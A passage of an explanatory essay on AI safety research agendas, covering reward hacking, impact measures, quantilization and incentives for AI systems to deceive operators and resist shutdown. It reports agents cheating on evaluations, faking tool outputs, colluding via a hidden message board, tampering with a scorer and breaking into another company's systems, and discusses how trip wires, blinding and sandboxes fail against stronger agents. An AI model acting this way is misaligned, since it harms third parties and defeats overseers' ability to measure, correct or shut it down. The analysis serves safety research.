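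3. **Abstract rewards.** Some rewards depend on concepts that a neural network has to learn, and carefully altered inputs can fool such networks. An abnormally high value along just one of many dimensions may be enough to make a learned reward hackable.
4. **Goodhart's law.** An office robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, so a designer might reward it for using bleach. The robot could then pour the bleach down the drain.
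5. **Feedback loops.** An advertising system that shows popular adverts in larger type makes them more popular still, so a brief burst of clicks can turn into permanent dominance.
6. **Environmental embedding.** A reward has to be computed somewhere, such as in a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent that can act broadly enough could tamper with it. Researchers often call this wireheading.

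Some of these causes depend more on optimization pressure than others. The advertising loop would run with no search at all, and a person watching it could probably spot and correct it. The bleach example and the learned concepts resemble the heavy-tailed case above, because a harder search finds larger errors. Closing the eyes and tampering with the reward resemble the camera plan, which is harmless until a search is wide enough to find it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" adds that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward won't be inclined to stop, which makes the problem worse for agents that run for a long time.

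### MIRI's sandwich

The corresponding topic on MIRI's list is generalizable environmental goals. Taylor and colleagues think all reward hacking can be seen as a failure to give a system suitable goals about its environment. This is a very good description of the robot that closes its eyes, but it fits the bleach example less well, because the amount of bleach used is already a fact about the environment and the designer chose the wrong fact.

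Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that has to make sure someone gets lunch. Its designers could train it with a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button whenever there is food in the room. But the training data fit two goals equally well, putting food in the room and making all three report food. The designers could add sensors that are harder to fool, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that this would scale to highly capable systems. The researchers want a system that wouldn't rate fooling all the sensors highly even if it found a way to. In the version of her talk that MIRI published, Taylor asks for a system that gets better at making sandwiches as its capabilities grow, without reaching a "tipping point" where it has an incentive to do something else.

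They sketch one way to build such a goal:

1. The system learns a model of the world. Each situation the world could be in is a state, described by a very large set of numbers.
2. A person puts a sandwich in the room while the system watches. The state that the system now believes the world to be in becomes the goal state, G.
3. The system learns a function φ that reduces any state to a short list of features. It chooses features that make its future observations easy to predict.
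4. The value of a state s is −‖φ(s) − φ(G)‖², which is the squared distance between its features and those of the goal state, with a minus sign. The best possible value is 0, when the features match.

Suppose in state A the system has put a real sandwich in the room. In state B it has put a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and has tricked the person into pressing the button. The sensor readings are the same in both states, so a reward based on them would be too. But the two states lead to different future observations. If the system moved the camera, the image would show a sandwich in A and a sheet of paper in B. Features that predict the future well should therefore put A and B far apart, and only A would be close to the goal.

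In state C the system has disconnected its camera and scale and plugged itself into a "delusion box", a virtual reality that it has programmed. The idea comes from Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. The box can show exactly what the system would see in state A, whatever the system does next. Since the predicted future observations are the same in both states, their features may be identical, and the system may value a fake sandwich in the box as much as a real one. Taylor and colleagues admit that a system has little reason to build the box when making a sandwich is easier, but they think it is more likely to do so when the task is very hard.

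Taylor and colleagues suggest also looking at the past. Just before entering the box, the system could still have stayed out and seen that there was no sandwich, so the features of that earlier state should be far from those of A. They propose allowing only "slow" features, which can't jump far from one moment to the next. The features of C then have to stay close to those of the earlier state, and so remain far from those of A. For instance, if the earlier state is 10 units from A and a single step can cover at most 1 unit, C is at least 9 units from A.

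They call the repair plausible and say that it needs both formal and experimental work. One weakness is that the limit applies to each step, so a system could still enter the delusion gradually, over ten or more steps. The repair therefore depends on entry being sudden. The limit also applies to honest work, whose features would have to approach the goal gradually.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also discusses the delusion box, but as an experiment. It suggests attaching one to ordinary reinforcement learning environments or, better still, building simulations in which an agent could fool itself by natural means, such as altering the light around it. Researchers would then look for learning methods that pursue the external goal anyway. They could have started on this in 2016, but a successful test would only show that an agent had resisted the delusions available in the simulation. MIRI's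 construction is meant to make a delusion worthless however the agent produces it, but nobody yet knew how to complete it.

### Which remedies depend on ignorance

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists ten possible remedies for reward hacking, which it describes as preliminary. Any that depend on the system's ignorance fail MIRI's test. Of the five remedies below, model lookahead works best against a much stronger agent, while reward capping and careful engineering partly work.

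**Adversarial blinding** trains an agent so that its internal calculations carry no information about some part of its environment, in this case how its reward is generated. It fails the test almost by definition, because how the reward works is a discoverable fact and a stronger agent would need fewer clues to discover it. Blinding could still make weaker agents safer, or at least slower to find a hack.

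Trip wires work only as long as the agent can't tell a planted weakness from a real one. An alert would be strong evidence of a problem at any level of capability, but a lack of alerts would become less informative as agents improved, because the agent might be behaving well or might have recognized the trap.

**Careful engineering** combines several safeguards, some of which hold up better than others against a stronger agent. A mathematical proof that a component has no flaw of a certain kind would hold against any agent, whatever it knows, provided that the proof's assumptions about the hardware and surroundings are true. Testing removes only the flaws that testers find, and a stronger agent may find others. A sandbox, which isolates the agent from its reward signal and from other computers, is only as secure as its weakest connection to the outside. Amodei and colleagues don't expect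 engineering to catch every bug, but they hope it could produce a highly reliable "core" agent that keeps the rest of the agent in check.

**Reward capping** sets a maximum reward, which removes the benefit of extreme scores whatever the agent knows. In the cleaning example with normal errors, if the engineer treats every score above 3 as a 3 and picks at random among the plans that reach it, the chosen plan is worth about 1.8 on average, however many plans there are. Choosing at random among good options is also the idea behind quantilizers, one of MIRI's proposals for limiting optimizers. A cap would deal with heavy tails too, so Kwa and colleagues recommend a bounded reward. But Amodei and colleagues point out that a cap won't stop the robot from closing its eyes. If cleaning usually earns the full reward but covering the camera always does, a reward maximizer will still cover the camera.

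**Model lookahead** is for agents that plan with a model of the world. Designers use the agent's current reward function to score the future states it predicts, and can give a negative score to any plan that replaces that function. Amodei and colleagues compare this to a person who would enjoy an addictive drug after taking it but doesn't want to become an addict. Lookahead removes the motive for tampering, so it doesn't depend on the agent's ignorance, and a better model of the world would only help the agent predict that tampering scores badly. However, the reward function must recognize a bad future. If it scores predicted camera images, a delusion box will get a perfect score. For a much stronger agent, lookahead would need the kind of goal that MIRI was trying to define, and a flawed goal would still be open to Goodhart's law.

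Two other remedies on the list face the same difficulty that made Taylor and colleagues doubt elaborate sensors. Combining several reward functions makes hacking harder, but some bad behaviours would still score well on all of them. Designers could also make the reward function an agent that searches for cases where the system assigns a high reward but a person would not. This agent could improve along with the system, but Amodei and colleagues note that it would have to be more powerful than the system.

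### Cheating from 2016 to 2026

In 2016, the year of both agendas, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an early example of reward hacking. They had trained an agent to play a boat-racing game with a flawed reward function, and as Kwa and colleagues recount, it got a high score without completing the course. Amodei had hoped researchers could learn from this kind of failure because it was easy to produce, easy to see and harmless.

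Ten years later, cheating was interfering with measurements of what AI systems can do. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

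METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. It had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with the same standard setup. Its time horizon depended on how METR treated those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
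|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest, and leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't purely a property of the model. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result. OpenAI also acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks" in its own documentation, quoted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

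In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) summarized their findings in a post of the same title.

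The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. One agent set up the board after deciding it couldn't solve its task legitimately, and within hours the group had a general method for getting the answers. The agents wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, and they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate and to interfere with the scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and the most common reason in their recorded reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

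This is close to what "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls environmental embedding, since the agents treated the scorer as another part of the world they could act on. It is also evidence against relying on blinding, because not knowing how the scorer worked gave many of the agents a reason to break into another company's systems to find out. Separate sandboxes also failed to isolate the agents, which found a shared internal service through which they could communicate. The optimization pressure was unusually strong, since there were many agents, they worked for days, and most of the activity came from an internal model that the investigators describe as highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. One agent, which had the same task as the board's founder but a larger budget, organized much of the research into cheating.

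Greenblatt says the investigation covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and relied on data from OpenAI, almost all of it from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI wrote a separate report that drew partly on the investigators' findings. In an earlier conference presentation, OpenAI had said that agents began using such boards during training in May, and that its own infrastructure was still compromised after 13 July. The investigators didn't check either claim.

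In June, METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected it. METR said it might worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. In the July data, more than 7% of the transcripts contained tool outputs that an agent had deliberately faked. All the fakes that Greenblatt and the other investigators saw were tests of the method and were easy to notice.

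## Limiting an optimizer: side effects, impact measures and mild optimization

Designers can't expect to find every flaw in an objective before a system exploits one, so both agendas also include research on limiting the damage. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats this as the problem of negative side effects, meaning harmful changes that the task didn't require. The matching topic on MIRI's list is impact measures. The list also includes two related topics, mild optimization and conservative concepts, which have no counterpart in "Concrete Problems" according to MIRI's chart of the agendas.

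Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over if that saves even a second, because the reward depends only on the box. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every possible mishap. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, because the way things already are may reflect what people want.

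Taylor and colleagues imagine a highly intelligent system that strips nearby houses for materials to build a house for a homeless family. They also want the new house to transform the family's life, which is itself a large effect. A good impact measure therefore has to penalize the damage to the neighbours but not the benefit to the family.

### Penalizing change

The obvious remedy is to penalize the system for changing the world. Its score becomes its reward minus λ × impact, where the designer sets the weight λ (lambda) according to how much they care about impact.

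Suppose the robot earns 10 for delivering the box and loses 1 for every minute it takes. The straight route takes two minutes and breaks the vase, while a detour takes five. The designer counts each changed object as one unit of impact, so the straight route has an impact of 2 (the box and the vase) and the detour has an impact of 1.

| Weight λ | Straight route (8 − 2λ) | Detour (5 − λ) | Do nothing | What the robot does |
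|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 | 0 | Breaks the vase |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Breaks the vase |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Takes the detour |
| 6 | −4 | −1 | 0 | Stays where it is |

The penalty works only for weights between 3 and 5, and even that range depends on how the designer counts changes. If emptying the box's old spot and filling its new one count as two changes, each route has one more unit of impact, and no weight makes the robot take the detour. It breaks the vase at weights up to about 2.7 and does nothing at higher ones. Amodei and colleagues warn about this sensitivity. For instance, a spinning fan could count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on the measure.

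The example doesn't specify what the designer compares the room with. The simplest choice is the room's initial state, but then the robot will resist changes it didn't cause. Suppose a colleague pins up a notice while the robot is working. At a weight of 4, the robot loses 4 points if the notice stays up, and removing it takes one minute, so the robot takes it down.

A better comparison is with what would have happened if the robot had followed a passive policy, such as standing still. The colleague would have pinned up the notice anyway, so the notice no longer counts against the robot, but removing it does. A passive policy is hard to define, though, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Amodei and colleagues suggest using a policy known to be safe but not very good as the baseline instead of inaction, and improving on it.

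The passive baseline also penalizes intended effects. Taylor and colleagues discuss a version by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, which summarizes the world in a few key features and compares the system's predictions for those features with and without its intervention. If the builder had done nothing, the owner would not have moved in, so any effects of living in the house on the owner's career or the local economy count as impact. The builder could therefore get a lower impact score by finishing the house and keeping the owner out.

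Taylor and colleagues suggest using cause and effect to separate intended changes from unintended ones. Effects that follow from achieving the goal, such as having somewhere to live, are probably intended, and the rest probably aren't. They admit that this test is imperfect. A badly designed house might collapse, which follows from building it but isn't intended, while spending money on materials is a separate effect that the owner would accept. They would also like the system to ask its operator about doubtful effects. A result in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) suggests that systems may need separate training to do this. Researchers trained software-using agents on examples of actions to avoid, but no version learned to ask for clarification in test tasks with an ambiguous contact.

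"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalizing an agent's influence, meaning its ability to change things, whether or not it uses that ability. A designer might want a cleaning robot to keep its water bucket away from delicate electronics, even if the robot has no plan to use water there. One measure of influence is empowerment, the largest amount of information that an agent's possible actions could convey about its future state. In a deterministic world, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different future states the agent can choose between. A robot locked in a small room would gain empowerment if it had the key.

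Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, not how much harm it could do. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. A robot that can move in 1,024 different ways has ten bits if a bystander writes down what it does, even though it has hardly affected anything. Penalizing empowerment could even lead a robot to smash a vase to remove its option of smashing it later.

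### Penalizing lost options

Later researchers still measured an agent's options, but in a different way. In 2019 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalizes actions that leave an agent less able to reach other states. A robot that has moved a box can move it back, but it can't unbreak a vase, so the penalty is mainly for breaking the vase.

In 2020 Alexander Turner and colleagues generalized this in attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its main one. The penalty for an action is the total change in how well the agent could achieve those goals, compared with doing nothing:

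penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here s is the current state, a is the action, a₀ is doing nothing, and Qᵢ is the reward that the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i if it took the action and then pursued only that goal. The designer usually divides the penalty by the sum of the Qᵢ values for doing nothing.

Suppose the auxiliary goals are displaying the vase and reaching a charger, and each is worth 10 if the robot does nothing. The straight route reduces the vase goal to 0 and leaves the charger goal at 10, for a penalty of 10/20, or 0.5. The detour leaves the vase goal at 10 but takes the robot slightly further from the charger, reducing that goal to 9, for a penalty of 1/20, or 0.05. With the same rewards as before, any weight between about 7 and 100 now makes the robot take the detour. The range is much wider because moving the box, which the designer wanted, hardly affects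 the robot's options.

The range vanishes if none of the auxiliary goals involves the vase, because the agent is then not penalized for breaking it. The method relies on the hope that an action with large effects on many auxiliary goals will also greatly affect what the designer cares about. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) identifies a related weakness, that the options AUP protects are the agent's own. The builder that locks the owner out may be as able to pursue its auxiliary goals as before.

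Changing the baseline helps with part of this problem. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing at that step, rather than with a history in which the agent never acted, so it avoids penalizing the same action repeatedly. Once the house is finished, doing nothing would let the owner move in, so locking the door would count as a change. But the builder could still lower its penalty by building a house whose door never opened. This stepwise baseline also brings back the problem with the heavy box, since doing nothing halfway through a lift may mean dropping it.

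Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP to systems built on language models. Calculating the best possible result on every auxiliary goal is impractical for such systems, so they replaced the Qᵢ with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller models or simple rules. An action is costly if the overseers score it very differently from a safe default, such as deferring to a person. They also adjust the weight as the system works:

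new λ = old λ + η(loss − α)

The loss, between 0 and 1, measures how badly the last action turned out, α is the failure rate the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 0.1, a complete failure raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions cancel one failure. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss stays at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations, as long as a large enough weight would prevent harmful actions. In tests on a modified set of coding tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent with adversarial aims. Violation rates closely matched the targets in these tests and in a set of games used to test for unethical behaviour.

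This guarantee suits harms that people can observe and survive. The weight rises only after something has gone wrong, and a 5% failure rate is too high if one failure is a catastrophe. Taylor and colleagues were thinking of guarantees that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), existing impact measures are also hard to apply to advanced agents in open-ended environments, because they need the state of the environment to be observable.

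### Satisficing

Even a good impact measure becomes another objective for a strong system to exploit. Taylor and colleagues describe a system, penalized for side effects, that uses every resource it has to keep bystanders from noticing it, as discreetly as possible. They also describe a system with the goal of making only 1,000 paper clips, which uses every resource and trick it has to make sure that it really made 1,000 and that its sensors weren't faulty.

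Mild optimization is meant to prevent this by limiting effort instead of impact. MIRI proposed it in May 2016 partly as insurance in case the impact measure was flawed, reasoning that large impacts are more likely to come from large efforts.

Satisficing, the best-known version of the idea, means accepting any option that is good enough. The term comes from the economist Herbert Simon, and Nick Bostrom had suggested building agents that satisfice instead of maximizing. Suppose an operator asks a clever system for at least 1,234,567 paper clips and will accept any plan with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan the system considers might be to make as many paper clips as is physically possible. That plan probably has a better than 99.9% chance of meeting the target, so the system accepts it. The rule requires a minimum chance of success but doesn't limit anything else about the plan. Bostrom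 acknowledged this flaw, and Taylor and colleagues note that satisficing works fine if a system comes across easy plans before extreme ones.

A satisficer might also build a maximizer and let it do the job, which could be a very effective way to reach the threshold.

### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative called a quantilizer, in a paper that MIRI summarized. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary way of behaving, such as a person's. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, for example the best 1%. If a person would hardly ever hand a decision to a maximizer, a quantilizer will rarely do so either.

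The advantage of a quantilizer is a guarantee about harms that the goal omits. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) the omitted harm it causes, which can't be negative.

1. The quantilizer gives up every action outside the top fraction q. The actions that remain had a total probability of q, so it divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1.
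2. Therefore Q(a) is D(a)/q for the actions it keeps and 0 for the rest. (An action on the boundary gets somewhat less than D(a)/q.) In every case Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.
3. Multiplying both sides by c(a) preserves the inequality because c(a) isn't negative. Adding up over all actions gives Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's expected cost. Quantilizing therefore multiplies any expected cost by at most 1/q.

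Suppose there are a million equally likely actions, one of which is a disaster, and q is 1%. The quantilizer picks at random from the best 10,000. If the disaster is among them, its probability rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. Otherwise it falls to zero. A maximizer would choose the disaster every time if the disaster ranked highest. The designer doesn't need to know which action is the disaster, and the limit on its probability holds however clever the system is.

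In the previous section's cleaning example, the robot covered its own camera in one plan out of 100,000, and picking the best of a million plans led to a true value of −5. A 1% quantilizer would choose such a plan at most once in 1,000 tries, and its average true value would be about 1.9.

Engineers more often control a system by penalizing it for moving away from a reference policy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with rewards from an automatic checker, proves that such a penalty limits how much a system's behaviour changes but not the direction of the change. A quantilizer doesn't control the direction either, but it limits how much more likely each action can become, whereas the usual penalty limits an average over actions. If a system raises the chance of a disaster from one in a million to one in 100 and otherwise behaves normally, its Kullback–Leibler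 divergence from the reference is only about 0.08. A 1% quantilizer can have a divergence of up to 4.6, so it can behave much less like the reference overall, but it can't raise the chance of disaster above one in 10,000.

### The base distribution

The base distribution is hard to choose. Taylor and colleagues want one for which a random action in the top 1% will probably do the job, while a random action from the whole distribution is still safe. Imitating people seems a sensible choice for tasks that people sometimes do well. But if a person would find a cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, q has to be around one in a billion. The upper limit on the probability of a disaster that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution then becomes 1,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

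The best value of q depends on how much hidden harm there is. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a lower limit on performance when hidden effects are never good. This limit is the average score of the chosen actions minus k/q, where k is the largest average hidden harm that actions from the base distribution could do.

| Fraction kept (q) | Average score | Largest hidden cost (k/q) | Guaranteed performance |
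|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 20 | −16.6 |

Selecting harder keeps raising the score, but after a while the possible hidden cost rises much faster.

If hidden effects can also be good without limit, the guarantee no longer holds. A person's ordinary actions might do unknown harm that unknown benefits cancel out, and a quantilizer could leave out the beneficial actions. Carey proves that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If losses have a limit but benefits don't, either imitating or maximizing gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. *When to use quantilization* concludes that the hidden effects of fully general, autonomous tasks probably have no limit in either direction, and leaves open whether the case where quantilizing is useful covers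 any important task.

MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. A 1% quantilizer can make one action 100 times more likely, so over ten decisions it can make a particular sequence 100¹⁰ times more likely. There would then be almost no protection against a disaster that takes ten unusual steps. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, assuming that costs are independent, and gives an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

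Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from what the designer wanted:

- **Mountain Car:** a car between two hills should reach a finish line, but the score was how far right it went. Carey recorded 901 human runs.
- **Hopper:** a simulated body should hop forward, but the score was how far it leaned. There were 3,835 runs.
- **Video Pinball:** the designer wanted a high score without a known trick that traps the ball between two bumpers. There were 380 runs.

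In all three, the reinforcement learner got a high score by exploiting the flaw but did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better at it. The 1% quantilizer also did much better than plain imitation on Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including Video Pinball, the only one where the theory gave a guarantee. Carey points out that the quantilizers learned from samples of human play and only approximated the ideal version. The pinball task is close to a test that Taylor and colleagues proposed in 2016, in which an agent should get a high score in an Atari-like game without using its glitches.

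*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an earlier analysis of agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong, also found a trade-off. A quantilizing agent may give up a lot of the reward it observes, but it often gets more true reward than an ordinary reinforcement learner.

### Conservative concepts

Mild optimization limits the search for plans, and conservative concepts limit what counts as success. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and now has to make screwdrivers. Very tiny ones are cheaper and easier to produce, and the system's concept of a screwdriver may well include them. The designers want a pretty average screwdriver. (In May, MIRI had made the same point about extremely small burritos.)

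The simplest concept that fits the examples probably has many strange cases at its edges. The narrowest concept contains only the 10,000 screwdrivers in the training data, so the system would report that it can't make any new ones. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates the choice with numbers. A person says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of a concept, and that 4, 14 and 28 aren't. "All odd numbers" fits and is simple. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is more conservative, "primes between 3 and 19" is more conservative still, and "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" doesn't generalize beyond the examples.

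Training a classifier and asking for the object it is most confident about makes the problem worse, because the search moves toward examples unlike anything in the training data. Asking for objects that a second system can't distinguish from real screwdrivers isn't enough either. That system may detect differences the maker can't avoid, for example because the maker doesn't have the exact shade of paint.

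Taylor had proposed her own measure in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. It finds the product whose probability is increased by the largest factor when the system's distribution replaces the natural distribution of the examples. The base-2 logarithm of that factor is the number of "bits of unnaturalness". By the same proof as for quantilizers, any expected cost under a system with n bits is at most 2ⁿ times what it is under the natural distribution. A 1% quantilizer has at most about 6.6 bits.

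The measure counts every departure against the system. A new cooking method produces burritos that the old methods would almost never have made, so a system with a strict limit might be unable to use it. The bits also add up, so a batch of 100 burritos at one bit each can reach 100 bits. Taylor worried that a large batch could reveal nearly the whole distribution the system was drawing from, which might contain dangerous messages.

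In 2016, Taylor and colleagues weren't sure what would count as a "reasonable" conservative concept, or whether concepts that match people's intuitions about caution form a natural category. They gave the example of a cooking robot that finds the fridge understocked and has to decide whether the cat is food. A conservative robot assumes it isn't, because it is safer to count too few things as food than too many, but they didn't know how to formalize that reasoning.

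### Whether weak systems need limits

Taylor and colleagues write that many modern AI systems are mild optimizers only because they lack resources and capabilities, and that this becomes harder to rely on as systems improve. The arithmetic of quantilizers supports this. If a randomly generated plan has a one-in-a-million chance of being disastrous, a program that generates 100 plans and keeps the best has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a disaster. A 1% quantilizer has the same limit, but here the limit comes from the program's small search. A program that generates a million plans has a 63% chance of coming across a disaster.

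Mild optimization matters mainly for strong optimizers, but the other problems can also arise in weak systems. A robot can break a vase in its path without any clever search, and a weak system can have a badly drawn concept, as the classifier that mistook a panda for a gibbon did. Greater capability makes these problems worse, because a stronger builder can strip more houses and a stronger search can find stranger screwdriver designs.

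The two lists are also closer on mild optimization than MIRI's chart suggests. "Concrete Problems" lists reward capping, which removes the benefit of extreme scores, as one remedy for reward hacking. It also proposes starting from a safe but mediocre policy and improving on it, which is similar to choosing a base distribution. But Amodei and colleagues didn't make either idea a research problem in its own right or ask how to stop a capable system from trying too hard.

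Engineers now routinely limit optimization. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes two common methods, keeping a system's policy close to a base policy and stopping its training early, and treats both as ways of constraining capability. They reduce the harm from a wrong objective, but also the value the system can produce. Choosing the quantilizer's q involves the same trade-off, which is most severe for the tasks MIRI cared about most, because people would hardly ever accomplish them.

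## Goal-directedness: incentives to deceive operators and resist shutdown

Impact measures and mild optimization limit the harm from a flawed objective, and operators can try to fix the problems that remain, provided the system doesn't resist. MIRI's agenda gives much more weight to the possibility of resistance than "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does, because the two documents describe rather different agents.

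### Exploiting a flaw and hiding one

Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a buffer overflow in its reward function, a programming error that lets oversized inputs overwrite nearby memory. The agent can use it to get an extremely high reward. To the agent, the error is "simply how the environment works", so exploiting it is as valid as any other strategy. People are mostly another part of that environment. The cleaning robot, for instance, might hide when people are around so that they can't tell it about new kinds of mess.

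The cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" could learn to hide by trial and error. If hiding leads to more reward, training reinforces it, and the robot doesn't need to know anything about what people think.

Taylor and colleagues consider learning systems that can represent facts about their programmers' beliefs and desires. If the programmers find out that the objective is wrong, they will want to repair it, and the repaired system probably wouldn't achieve the current objective. A system that understands this has what the report calls a "natural incentive" to conceal the defect. The system is much less likely to learn concealment by trial and error, because after a repair it learns from the new objective, so it has to predict the repair.

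In MIRI's report, a system "has beliefs" about a rich and complex domain if it is "capable of making predictions (or answering questions)" about it, and "has goals" if it is "optimizing some objective function". Neither definition requires consciousness or human-like desires. A chess program that searches ahead has beliefs about chess and the goal of winning, but it has no reason to stop its owner from unplugging the computer, because it models only the chessboard.

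The definition of goals is also unclear for learning systems. Training optimizes an objective, but the trained system may only repeat behaviors that scored well. The argument about concealment depends on goal-directedness, the degree to which a system chooses actions because it predicts they will bring about some outcome.

The contrast between the agents isn't complete. "Concrete Problems" warns that an agent might coerce the person who supplies its reward, and to do this well the agent would need at least a crude model of that person. The paper also proposes "variable indifference", which would let an agent maximize its reward without trying to manipulate human behaviour. But it mentions shutdown only in passing, in its section on side effects, where it calls the issue "an interesting problem in its own right".

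### From almost any goal to staying switched on

MIRI took its general argument from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. Researchers now usually call these instrumental incentives, or reasons to seek something because it helps with almost any goal.

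His example in a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a robot whose only goal is to play chess:

- **Self-preservation:** the robot can't play chess after someone has switched it off.
- **Goal preservation:** if someone gives it a different goal, it will probably play less chess.
- **Resources:** more energy, matter and computing time allow more or better chess, and the robot has no built-in concern for whoever owns them.
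- **Self-improvement:** a better algorithm pays off in every later game.

Omohundro recognized exceptions. For example, a system in a conflict might add a desire for revenge, even to its own detriment, to its goals and show the change to its opponent as a deterrent. He thought such cases were too unusual to undermine the general pattern.

In the version of her talk that MIRI published, Taylor put numbers on a similar example. A robot's goal really is to have a sandwich in the room, so reward hacking isn't the problem. Walking over and making one has a 99.9% chance of success, but a person might step in and shut the robot off. A plan that makes such interventions less likely might raise the chance of success to 99.9999%. The risk of failure would then fall from one in 1,000 to one in a million, which is only possible if interventions cause nearly all the failures. A system that maximizes the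 probability of a sandwich will choose the second plan however small the gain, which here is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Interfering with people is risky, however. Suppose they always respond to a failed attempt by shutting the robot down before it makes the sandwich. If an attempt works with probability p, the robot's overall chance of success is p × 0.999999. This is better than the 0.999 chance it has if it leaves people alone only if p is above about 0.999. But if the operators have already decided to shut it down, and leaving them alone gives it only a 1% chance of finishing, any attempt with more than about a 1% chance of working improves its odds. The incentive to resist therefore depends on how capable the robot is and how likely people already were to intervene.

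The argument has several premises, and only some of them depend on capability:

| Premise | Does it depend on capability? |
|---|---|
| The system chooses actions by predicting how they will affect its goal | Partly. Prediction takes capability, but a capable system could also act mainly from habit |
| Its goal concerns a future that an intervention would change | No. A system that cares only about its answer to the present question has little reason to stay on |
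| It knows that people can switch it off or change its goal | Yes, and also on what information it has |
| It can prevent this at an acceptable risk | Yes, and also on what people let it control |
| It looks for the best plan and doesn't settle for a good one | Partly. A weak search may miss the plan, and mild optimization is meant to stop the search early |
| Nothing in its objective outweighs the gain | No. This depends on what the designers managed to specify |

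A weak system may be easy to shut down only because it doesn't know about the off switch or can't do anything about it. That kind of safeguard fails MIRI's test.

### Resources in a model universe

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) made a mathematical model of the part of Omohundro's informal argument that concerns resources. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions. An agent spends resources to act in each region, some actions produce new resources, and the agent picks the strategy whose final state it values most. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask what happens to a region the agent doesn't care about, such as one where people live.

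They call a series of actions in a region a "cheap lunch" if it pays back whatever resources it uses and yields something new. Solar panels, for example, cost energy to make but later return more. They prove three main results:

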